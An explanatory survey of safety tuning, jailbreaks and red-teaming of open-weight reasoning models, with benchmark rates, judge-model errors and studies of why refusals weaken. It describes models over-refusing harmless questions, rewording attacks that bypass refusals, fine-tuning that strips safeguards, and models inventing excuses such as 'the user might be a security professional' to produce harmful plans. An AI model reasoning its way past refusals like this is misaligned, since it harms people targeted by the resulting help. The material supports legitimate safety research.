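# Safety alignment and red-teaming of open-weight reasoning models that are not yet fully safety-tuned

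## Open reasoning models and what safety tuning adds to them

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are among the best known. Some developers have released such models after thorough training in mathematics, code and agent work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps) but only a first round of safety tuning. Safety tuning is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. How much a first round can achieve depends on what the model learned in earlier training and on what other people can do with it afterwards.

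### Weights, reasoning traces and the order of training

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers until they hold everything the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so anyone with the weights file can run and alter the model but can't see how it was made.

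A reasoning model produces intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before its final answer. Companies that serve closed models usually hide the trace. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that the trace is part of an open-weight model's output, so a refusal at the end offers little protection if the trace already contains the harmful instructions. They therefore judge the trace and the answer separately.

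Most developers describe their training only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, so they are a good guide to the usual order. The first stage in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) was pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from web pages, scientific documents and other general text. Training on a further 100 billion tokens improved the model's mathematics, code and question answering, and a short extra stage taught it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in how to respond to requests.

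Post-training followed, with three stages for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples that include long reasoning traces. In preference tuning, it sees pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek used the same kinds of training for R1 but arranged the stages differently. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, training the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days.

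Safety tuning usually happens in those last days. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company pretrained this closed model on general data, then post-trained it on tasks, tool use and "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors". Such demonstrations are worked examples like any others, except that the request is harmful and the response declines it. Preference tuning can add pairs in which refusing is preferred to complying, and reinforcement learning can reward refusal.

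*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have found it hard to remove afterwards. Because safety tuning comes late in training, a model that refuses to explain something dangerous usually still contains the knowledge needed to explain it.

### Refusals, jailbreaks, red-teaming and guardrails

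A harmless example can illustrate four terms that recur in this subject. Suppose a school runs a homework tutor on a language model and wants it never to give students the answers to graded questions.

In a refusal, a model declines a request, as when a school's AI tutor offers a pupil a hint instead of the answer to question four. A jailbreak is an input designed to obtain help that the model would refuse if asked directly. For example, another pupil might get the answers by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud. Red-teaming means trying such tricks on the model and recording which ones work, as the school's staff might do before term starts. A guardrail is a program separate from the model that checks what goes in, what comes out or what the model does. The school could use one to compare every outgoing message with the answer key and block any match.

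A model can also fail by refusing a harmless request because it shares a topic with a harmful one. Evaluators call this over-refusal and report it alongside the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them, but guardrails such as input filters have to be run separately. xAI runs input filters on Grok 4 Fast and puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy before every conversation, which it can do because it controls the servers. With an open-weight model, the person who downloads it decides whether to run a filter.

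### Three states of a released model

Before releasing a model, a developer may train it only for reasoning, give it preliminary safety alignment (one limited round of safety tuning), or harden it through repeated testing and retraining. These labels describe what the developer did, so people still have to measure how the model behaves.

The RL-Zero variants of Olmo 3 are close to the reasoning-only state. Ettinger and colleagues made them for research by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, skipping the other two stages. Latif and colleagues then gave twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B harmful requests from two public test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. They took one response per request and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label each final answer safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the versions.

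| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics only | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Think (reasoning), after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct (direct answers), after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the model about as unsafe as the base it started from. Other RL-Zero variants ranged on SORRY-Bench from 10.3% for the one trained to follow precise instructions to 55.7% for the one labelled General. Training without the full sequence can therefore move the rate substantially in either direction, and a reasoning-only model's label is not a reliable guide to its safety. In the two branches with fuller training, most of the improvement came by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then raised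 the unsafe rate in both, and the final Instruct model gave twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as it had two stages earlier. A safety score measured partway through training therefore does not carry over to the released model. The branches differ in their data and aims as well as in whether they reason, so the table cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

The clearest historical example of preliminary safety alignment is QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model with 32.5 billion parameters that Alibaba's Qwen team released in November 2024. On the model card, the team wrote that the model excelled in math and coding and that it "requires enhanced safety measures to ensure reliable and secure performance". The team also told users to be careful when deploying it.

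Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of the card, which are more informative than the final one. In the oldest wording, Qwen stated that it had optimized the model only for reasoning tasks such as code and math. In an edit titled *Update README.md*, the account hzhwcmhf replaced this with a fuller warning that the model had "basic safety measures" that needed significant enhancement, that it might produce harmful responses or be vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and that the team was working on improvements for future releases. In a later edit with the same title, hzhwcmhf cut what remained of that warning down to the current sentence. Qwen deserves credit for releasing the model early and being open about it. But the final card indicates that something is missing without specifying what, and it gives no failure rate from which to judge how much. The card's sample code begins by telling the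 model that it is "a helpful and harmless assistant", but any user can delete that instruction.

Hardening a model means repeatedly attacking it, turning the successful attacks into training data, and retraining it. More than one round is useful because a model that behaves well on plainly worded requests may not do so when they are reworded. When Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style.

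On the published evidence, gpt-oss comes closest to being hardened among open-weight reasoning models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how, before release, the company fine-tuned the larger model for harmful use, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. This is an unusually demanding test, but it is less clear how much retraining accompanied it, since Casper and colleagues found no mention in OpenAI's documentation of training the model to resist such modification.

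Training models to resist attack does not fully protect them, even when companies keep the weights private. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that these training methods improved during 2025, but that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

### What changes when the weights are public

A developer can fix a fault in a closed model for every user on the day it finds it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

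QwQ-32B-Preview has also been copied and modified, though on a smaller scale. At one count, Hugging Face listed 98 derivatives, including 64 compressed copies, 21 merges with other models and eight fine-tuned versions. Qwen has since released a successor, QwQ-32B, which NVIDIA describes on its *qwen / qwq-32b* page as competitive with DeepSeek-R1. According to OpenRouter's *QwQ 32B Preview* page, which tracks the companies that host the model, no provider has offered it since October 23, 2025, but people can still run the copies on their own machines.

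Once the weights are public, the developer also cannot check who uses the model, watch for misuse or close an account, and anyone can alter the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken those safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them sufficiently burdensome.

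Safety tuning is still worth doing even though others can strip it out, largely because many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues note. It determines how the model behaves for everyone who runs it unmodified, including companies that build products on it and inherit its flaws. It does far less against a determined person with some training data. The potential harm in both cases grows as models become more capable, and Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in February 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible.

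There are still good reasons to release some weights openly. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Open weights let people without that money adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own computers. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model near the frontier. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which releases such models itself, calls safe open-weight models public goods, partly because outsiders can inspect the choices made in training them. Casper and colleagues want a mix of open and closed development. They think releasing some models openly might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate power or hold back science, and they admit that nobody yet knows how much risk open release adds.

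The paper's main contribution is a list of 16 open technical problems. The list excludes ordinary safety tuning and guardrails because it covers only methods with distinct implications for open weights, and users can switch off a filter.

Three of the problems concern training data: which kinds of harm filtering works for, how to filter across languages and model sizes, and whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless material. Filtering has sharply reduced what some models know about biological threats, but it does not seem to build lasting refusals. Three more problems concern training that resists tampering: making models permanently forget dangerous knowledge, planting false beliefs about dangerous procedures, and stopping models from using harmful information they look up. Developers often report that these defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples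 or more, but independent testers have generally broken them within several hundred steps (updates of the weights).

Four problems concern testing how models hold up to tampering. Researchers lack standard benchmarks, agreement on which modifications to include, a way to tell essential attacks from redundant ones, and the means to test thousands of derivative models. Another three concern releasing models in stages, for instance by keeping part of the model on the developer's servers. The difficulties there are theft of the private part, delay, and the cost of special hardware or encryption. The last three concern tracing models after release, through watermarks that survive modification, methods for inferring which model descends from which, and proofs of how a developer trained a model.

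Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 for these five kinds of safeguard. Six of the ten developers mentioned curating data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported any test under tampering. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing, and the documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 covered none of the five. Developers may have done work they did not report, but people deciding whether to use these models have only the documentation to rely on.

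## Measuring how safe the model is before safety training

Qwen warned that QwQ-32B-Preview needed better safety measures but did not say how often the model failed. A developer needs to measure this before training such a model further, to tell whether the training helped and how much it reduced the model's usefulness. The developer gives the unmodified model harmful requests in plain words, harmful requests in the form of known jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful, then saves and grades every reasoning trace and answer.

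How often a model refuses can depend as much on its settings as on the requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put 250 harmless questions to Meta's Llama 2. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 14% without it. Since users can delete the system prompt, a baseline should include a run without one.

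### Choosing the requests

AdvBench, a list of 520 short harmful instructions, is one of the most widely used tests but also one of the weakest. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of its items were near-identical to another item and more than 11% were almost exact copies. The wording is also unlike real misuse, because it repeats phrases such as "without getting caught" and few criminals would state their intent so openly. Ten models complied with an average of 3.86% of the original items. When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming words but kept the harmful purpose, the average rose to 87.54%. A low compliance rate on AdvBench may therefore show little more than that a model reacts to certain words. A high rate is more informative, because a model that fails this test has very little protection.

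HEx-PHI contains 300 direct requests for things that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. Models tend to fail on it more often than on AdvBench, so it is better for telling them apart, but 300 requests are too few to detect rare failures.

WildJailbreak tests models on disguised requests, based on tactics that real users have tried on chatbots. Developers can train a model on one portion of the dataset and test it on another, but a model that does well on this test may still fail to resist an unfamiliar trick. The prompts are fixed, so they can't measure how well a model resists attacks that adapt to its replies.

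XSTest is the usual starting point for measuring over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues wrote its 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. One asks where to buy a can of coke, another how to build a weapon in Minecraft. They also wrote 200 harmful counterparts by changing a few words, to catch models that answer everything. All the prompts are single English sentences, and they are now easy for strong models. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all 250 harmless questions properly.

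XSTest is still useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, kept both XSTest and OR-Bench but dropped another over-refusal test, from WildGuard, as saturated, meaning that models' scores were too similar to tell them apart. XSTest can also detect damage from safety tuning, since a model that answered nearly everything before training may start refusing afterwards.

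OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 harmful prompts for contrast. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. In a check against expert labels, the vote wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. Cui and colleagues consider a tenth an overestimate.

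On 80,000 prompts, that would be about 1,400 mistakes, more than the whole hard subset contains. Mistakes are also likely to be more common in the hard subset, because Cui and colleagues filled it with prompts that at least three leading models had refused. *DDOR* (2026) identifies one such mistake, a question about making illicit funds look legitimate, which a model loses marks for correctly refusing. Developers should therefore read a sample of the refusals before training a model to stop making them.

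### Calculating the rates

The two basic measures are simple fractions:

Attack success rate = harmful requests that get a harmful answer ÷ harmful requests tested

Over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refuses ÷ harmless requests tested

Neither attack success rate nor over-refusal rate is very informative alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%. Real models show a milder version of this trade-off. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

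Both rates also depend on how the evaluator counts. Röttger and colleagues count full and partial refusals separately. In a partial refusal, the model declines and then answers anyway, or answers only in part. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so including partial refusals raises its over-refusal rate from 38% to 59.6%.

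Definitions of attack success rate vary even more. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes several in current use. One averages success over repeated attempts at each request. Another counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, and a third counts it as broken if any of several different attacks succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, the average rate is 2%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Readers therefore can't compare published rates without knowing the number of attempts.

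### A worked example with two 8B models

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such a baseline in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* before testing a new training method. They tested Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They used LlamaGuard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, to identify harmful answers. The table converts their percentages back into counts and adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

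| Model | Test | Harmful answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench | 10 of 520 | 1.92% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | HEx-PHI | 40 of 300 | 13.33% | 9.9% to 17.6% |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | AdvBench | 183 of 520 | 35.19% | 31.2% to 39.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | HEx-PHI | 132 of 300 | 44.00% | 38.5% to 49.7% |

Each interval gives the range of true failure rates compatible with the count, assuming the requests are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Qwen3-8B's two intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference between its scores. A developer who ran only AdvBench would have reported a failure rate about one-seventh of the rate on HEx-PHI. The AdvBench intervals should be somewhat wider, because some of its 520 requests are near-copies of others and don't count as separate tests.

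On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 42.80% of the prompts and the DeepSeek model to 49.90%. The gap between the models was much larger on AdvBench, so whatever extra safety training Qwen3-8B had seems to have worked mainly on plain requests. Neither model often refused questions it should have answered. Their over-refusal rates on XSTest were 3.2% and 4.0%, or eight and ten questions out of 250.

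A perfect score would also leave some doubt. A model that fails 1% of requests still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent requests without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests. Most safety benchmarks are much smaller than that, and someone running an open-weight model at home can try as many requests as they like.

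Miao and colleagues then showed each model the requests it had answered harmfully, together with its own reasoning traces, and asked it to assess whether it had taken safety into account. The DeepSeek model identified the danger in 150 of its 183 AdvBench failures (82%), 92 of its 132 HEx-PHI failures (70%) and about 45% of its WildJailbreak failures. Qwen3-8B identified it in six of its ten AdvBench failures, which is compatible with a true rate between 31% and 83%. Its 100% score on the harmful XSTest questions is based on a single failure.

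Miao and colleagues call this ability latent safety awareness. If they are right, a developer may not need to train the model to recognize danger, only to apply that recognition before answering. The DeepSeek figures are good evidence that the model can often recognize a danger it did not act on the first time. But asking a model for a safety review encourages it to find a problem, and Miao and colleagues don't report how often it would raise the same alarm about harmless requests. The lower rate on WildJailbreak also suggests that a disguised request that gets past the model once will often do so again on review. Miao and colleagues write that recognition was always higher than the attack success rate, but for the DeepSeek model on WildJailbreak it was lower (44.79% against 49.90%). The comparison means little anyway, because recognition is measured as a share of failures and attack success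 as a share of all requests.

### How judge models err

A baseline can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Most evaluators therefore use a judge model, which receives the request, the answer and a set of criteria, and returns a label or a score. Some earlier work searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". *JailMeter* (2026) considers this too crude to establish whether a jailbreak worked, since an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless. Studies also use judge models inconsistently, since some have them score toxic language and others harmfulness.

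Measuring over-refusal requires a different judge from measuring harmfulness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a safety classifier will correctly label the refusal of a harmless question as safe, and so miss the over-refusal. Phrase matching works better if the model refuses in standard wording, but base models often do not, and lightly safety-tuned models may not either. A general language model that sorts answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal is probably the better judge for a baseline.

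*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most worrying evidence about judges. It collected human ratings of 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack and compared them with the verdicts of four judges, including LlamaGuard-3. On a selection balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

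Such errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. This attack samples many responses to slightly altered copies of a request, and each extra response is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag a harmless response as harmful.

The result is less alarming than the title suggests, because the researchers saved effort by having people rate only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to grade, so a judge in an ordinary baseline should be right far more than half the time. The human raters also counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work, so some of their disagreement with the judges may come from different definitions of "harmful". The finding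 still matters for attack success rates, which count only answers that a judge has flagged. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested smaller judges, of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and similarly concludes that the reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

Developers can correct for some of this. People label a random sample of answers, including ones the judge passed as safe. From these labels the developer estimates *f*, the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flags, and *m*, the share of harmful answers that it misses. Then:

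Corrected rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and misses 20% of harmful ones. Correcting for these errors would lower Qwen3-8B's rate on AdvBench from 1.92% to about 1.2% but raise its rate on HEx-PHI from 13.33% to about 15.6%, because false alarms matter most when failures are rare and misses matter more as failures become common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that corrections can fail when the labelled sample differs from the answers under test. Safety training changes how a model writes, so the developer should label a fresh sample afterwards. When a baseline produces only ten or forty flagged answers, people can read them all.

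### Grading the reasoning trace as well as the answer

A judge that reads only final answers will miss harmful material in the reasoning trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues measured this in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), soon after DeepSeek released R1. They tested R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from it, and compared them with their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, and with OpenAI's closed o3-mini.

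The harmful requests came from four sets. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The others contained 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 attempts to misuse a tool for running code, and 200 conversations in which the model had instructions to deceive a simulated phishing victim. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were safe and, on three of the sets, whether the traces were safe. The table shows the percentage it judged safe.

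| Test | o3-mini answers | R1 answers | R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 70.1% | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 80.9% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Code tool misuse | 95.4% | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Phishing | 95.0% | 0.0% | not graded |

The safety gap between R1 and o3-mini was very large in cybersecurity and smaller elsewhere. Known jailbreaks succeeded 73.9% of the time against R1 and 56.6% against o3-mini, which is poor for both. o3-mini also refused slightly more harmless XSTest questions, 7.2% against 4.0%. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, was also weak, responding safely in only 14.6% of the cyberattack tests and none of the phishing conversations. Zhou and colleagues could not tell which protections OpenAI had put around o3-mini, so they may have been comparing a model without filters to one with them.

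R1's reasoning traces were less safe than its answers on every graded set. In the worst cases, the model worked through a harmful method, flagged the problem at the end and then refused. In milder cases, it flagged the danger early and moved to a safer topic, giving some general information along the way.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more capable models do more damage when they fail. They took AIR-Bench questions that both a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart had answered unsafely, and scored the answers with two reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response. The reasoning models' answers scored higher for helpfulness, which here means help with harmful requests. In the phishing test, they used Llama 3.3 to grade each model's social skills from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89, DeepSeek-V3 2.17, the distilled model 1.96 and Llama 3.3 itself 1.61.

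This matters because an attack success rate counts a vague answer and a detailed plan as one failure each. The evidence for it is suggestive at best, since it comes from two pairs of models and automated graders can favour long, well-organised answers whether or not they are correct. For the most dangerous subjects, a baseline needs experts to judge how much an answer would really help.

Later work confirms that traces tend to be worse than answers, but by less than these early figures might suggest. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each, and two judge models scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty kinds of harm. For all 15 models, the average trace was worse than the average answer, but by at most 0.028 points. Most prompts produced nothing harmful at either stage, so the averages are a poor guide to the rare serious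 cases.

Li and colleagues separately counted the cases in which a seriously harmful trace came before an acceptable answer. These made up 3.05% of cases for DeepMath-Zero-7B, a small mathematics model, but only 0.06% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.02% for gpt-oss-20b. Kimi K2.5 more often did the reverse, following an acceptable trace with a seriously harmful answer (0.16%, against 0.03% for a seriously harmful trace and an acceptable answer). Evaluators therefore can't grade the trace in place of the answer either.

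DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest average harm score of all 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, for both traces and answers, even though it had failed more than nine in ten cyberattack tests a year earlier. The choice of prompts helps explain the difference. Li and colleagues used general collections of harmful requests and everyday conversations, and averaged over twenty kinds of harm, most of which do not apply to any given prompt. A model with one severe weakness can therefore still score very well. Developers should report results for each type of harm before averaging them.

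Traces are also harder to grade. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on prompts, traces and answers, and 14 of them did worst on traces. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. The best classifier on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84% on traces and 86% on answers, while LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 63% on traces and 66% on answers. Most of the reference labels came from a vote among three large models, so these scores partly measure agreement with those models. Even with that caveat, the attack success rates that Miao and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model are less certain than their confidence intervals imply, because they used LlamaGuard-3-8B as the judge.

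## Why training a model to reason can weaken its refusals

A baseline measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not why. Many reasoning models start as chat models that refuse most such requests, then become far more compliant while learning mathematics or code. Failure to recognize harm seems to explain little of this change, since the models Miao and colleagues tested could often identify a harmful request when they reviewed it afterwards. Some models invent innocent reasons for the request, and others seem to abandon a refusal just before they answer. In other cases, the training has weakened earlier safety tuning, or the developer started from a model that never had any. A developer needs to know which cause applies because each needs a different repair.

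### Inventing an innocent explanation

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that developers had trained on harmless problems in mathematics, code or science. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests, the models they were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. The reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time, without any jailbreak.

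In many of these failures, the reasoning trace contained an excuse that the user had not offered. When asked for a plan to steal shoppers' credit card details, the small model s1.1-7B wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and produced the plan. In other traces, the excuse was that the request was for a story, that answering might do some good, or that the act might be legal in another country. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the excuses resemble the ones people use to get past models' refusals.

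They used GPT-5 to find these excuses and checked its results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. About 94% of the traces it flagged did contain an excuse, and it caught 93% of the traces that contained one. Excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model, so other causes must account for much of the problem.

The models do not seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach did not find phrases such as "maybe the user" in the examples, just 1,000 in total, used to train s1.1-7B to reason. The models could still identify harmful requests. More than 85% of the traces with excuses also included an acknowledgement that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the StrongREJECT requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This classification result is limited evidence,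 because every request in the set is harmful and a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

Better evidence comes from the models' internal states. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that tracks a trait. They find it by comparing the model's states when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Yong and Bach found one direction for willingness to comply and another for how harmful the model takes a request to be. Before writing any reasoning, s1.1-7B scored much higher on compliance than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it was made from.

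In 102 cases that Yong and Bach checked by hand, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. They then went back to the same point in each trace and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. With the rewritten sentences, compliance changed by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Since everything before the sentence was identical, this is good evidence that the excuse itself caused the shift. Pushing the model's internal state back towards "harmful" right after an excuse also made it refuse more often.

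The remedy tested was to retrain s1.1-7B from its original chat model on the same 1,000 problems plus only 50 examples of safety reasoning. In each example, the trace identifies the relevant policy, explains why the request breaks it, and ends in a refusal. Retraining cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no apparent loss in mathematics or science. The same treatment cut a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

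The repair was less effective on disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, the retrained s1.1-7B still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. More examples of the same kind would probably not help much, because the Llama model failed on 24.6% of WildJailbreak after training on 50 examples, and a comparison model trained on the full 1,000 failed on 21.4%. All of these examples used plainly worded requests, so the training data probably needs disguised ones too.

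The excuses also persisted, appearing in the traces of about 37% of the retrained model's safe responses. The model's compliance score had fallen, so the training seems to have made it more reluctant to help without making it reason much better. It might also refuse more harmless requests, which Yong and Bach did not measure. Anyone repeating this repair can check for this by running XSTest before and after.

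### Dropping the refusal before the answer

Anyone who reads the reasoning trace can see a model's excuses, but *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that a reader might not see. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state at one token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. They trained it on only 256 examples, and it was more than 95% accurate on examples it had not seen. They then applied it to every token from the start of a harmful request to the end of the reasoning trace.

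In models with poor safety records, including two that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the refusal score rose as the model reasoned, then levelled off about as high as in related models that do refuse. The score suddenly dropped at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning trace and are the same in every response, and the model then complied. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

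To find the cause, Yin and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They measured how much each head raised or lowered the refusal score at the cliff. Most had little effect, but a few, mainly in the later layers, lowered it substantially. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

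This experiment matters because the probe may not measure refusal alone. Its examples of refusals came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, while its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to detect harmful topics as well as upcoming refusals. If so, the plateau would show that the model had detected a harmful request, but not that it was about to refuse. Switching off the heads changed what the models wrote, so the heads affect refusal whatever the probe measures.

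Yin and colleagues do not recommend switching off heads as a permanent repair. The same heads may do other useful work, the rest of the network can compensate for the loss, and removing too many can make the output collapse. Standard software for running models would also need changes.

Instead, they used the cliff to choose training examples. For each example they calculated:

Misalignment score = highest refusal score during reasoning − refusal score just before the answer

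They selected the 700 examples with the largest drops from about 40,000 in the WildJailbreak training set, and fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on them. The table compares attack success rates after this training with rates after training on the whole set.

| Model and test | Before | 700 selected examples | All 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, JailbreakBench | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 7B, JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
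| 8B, WildJailbreak | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the selected examples achieved most of the benefit with less than 2% of the data, and it did less damage to general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 7B model's score fell from 45.4% to 44.7% with the selected examples and to 42.9% with the full set. It is unclear whether the selection method explains these results, because Yin and colleagues compared it with keyword matching and a judge model, both of which kept thousands of examples, but not with 700 examples chosen at random. Yong and Bach got a large improvement from 50 randomly chosen examples.

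The two explanations partly conflict. If a model's excuses gradually lead it to treat a request as harmless, its refusal score should fall during the trace instead of holding steady until the end. Most likely, responses fail in different ways and the average curve hides this, since excuses appear in only some failures. Neither study measured both effects on the same responses.

Research on ordinary chat models supports the idea that a model can keep recognizing harm while its refusals weaken. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points.

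At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. These models had reasoning switched off, so the result supports the refusal cliff only by analogy. But Cao and colleagues tested harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which rules out that a model was treating every request as dangerous.

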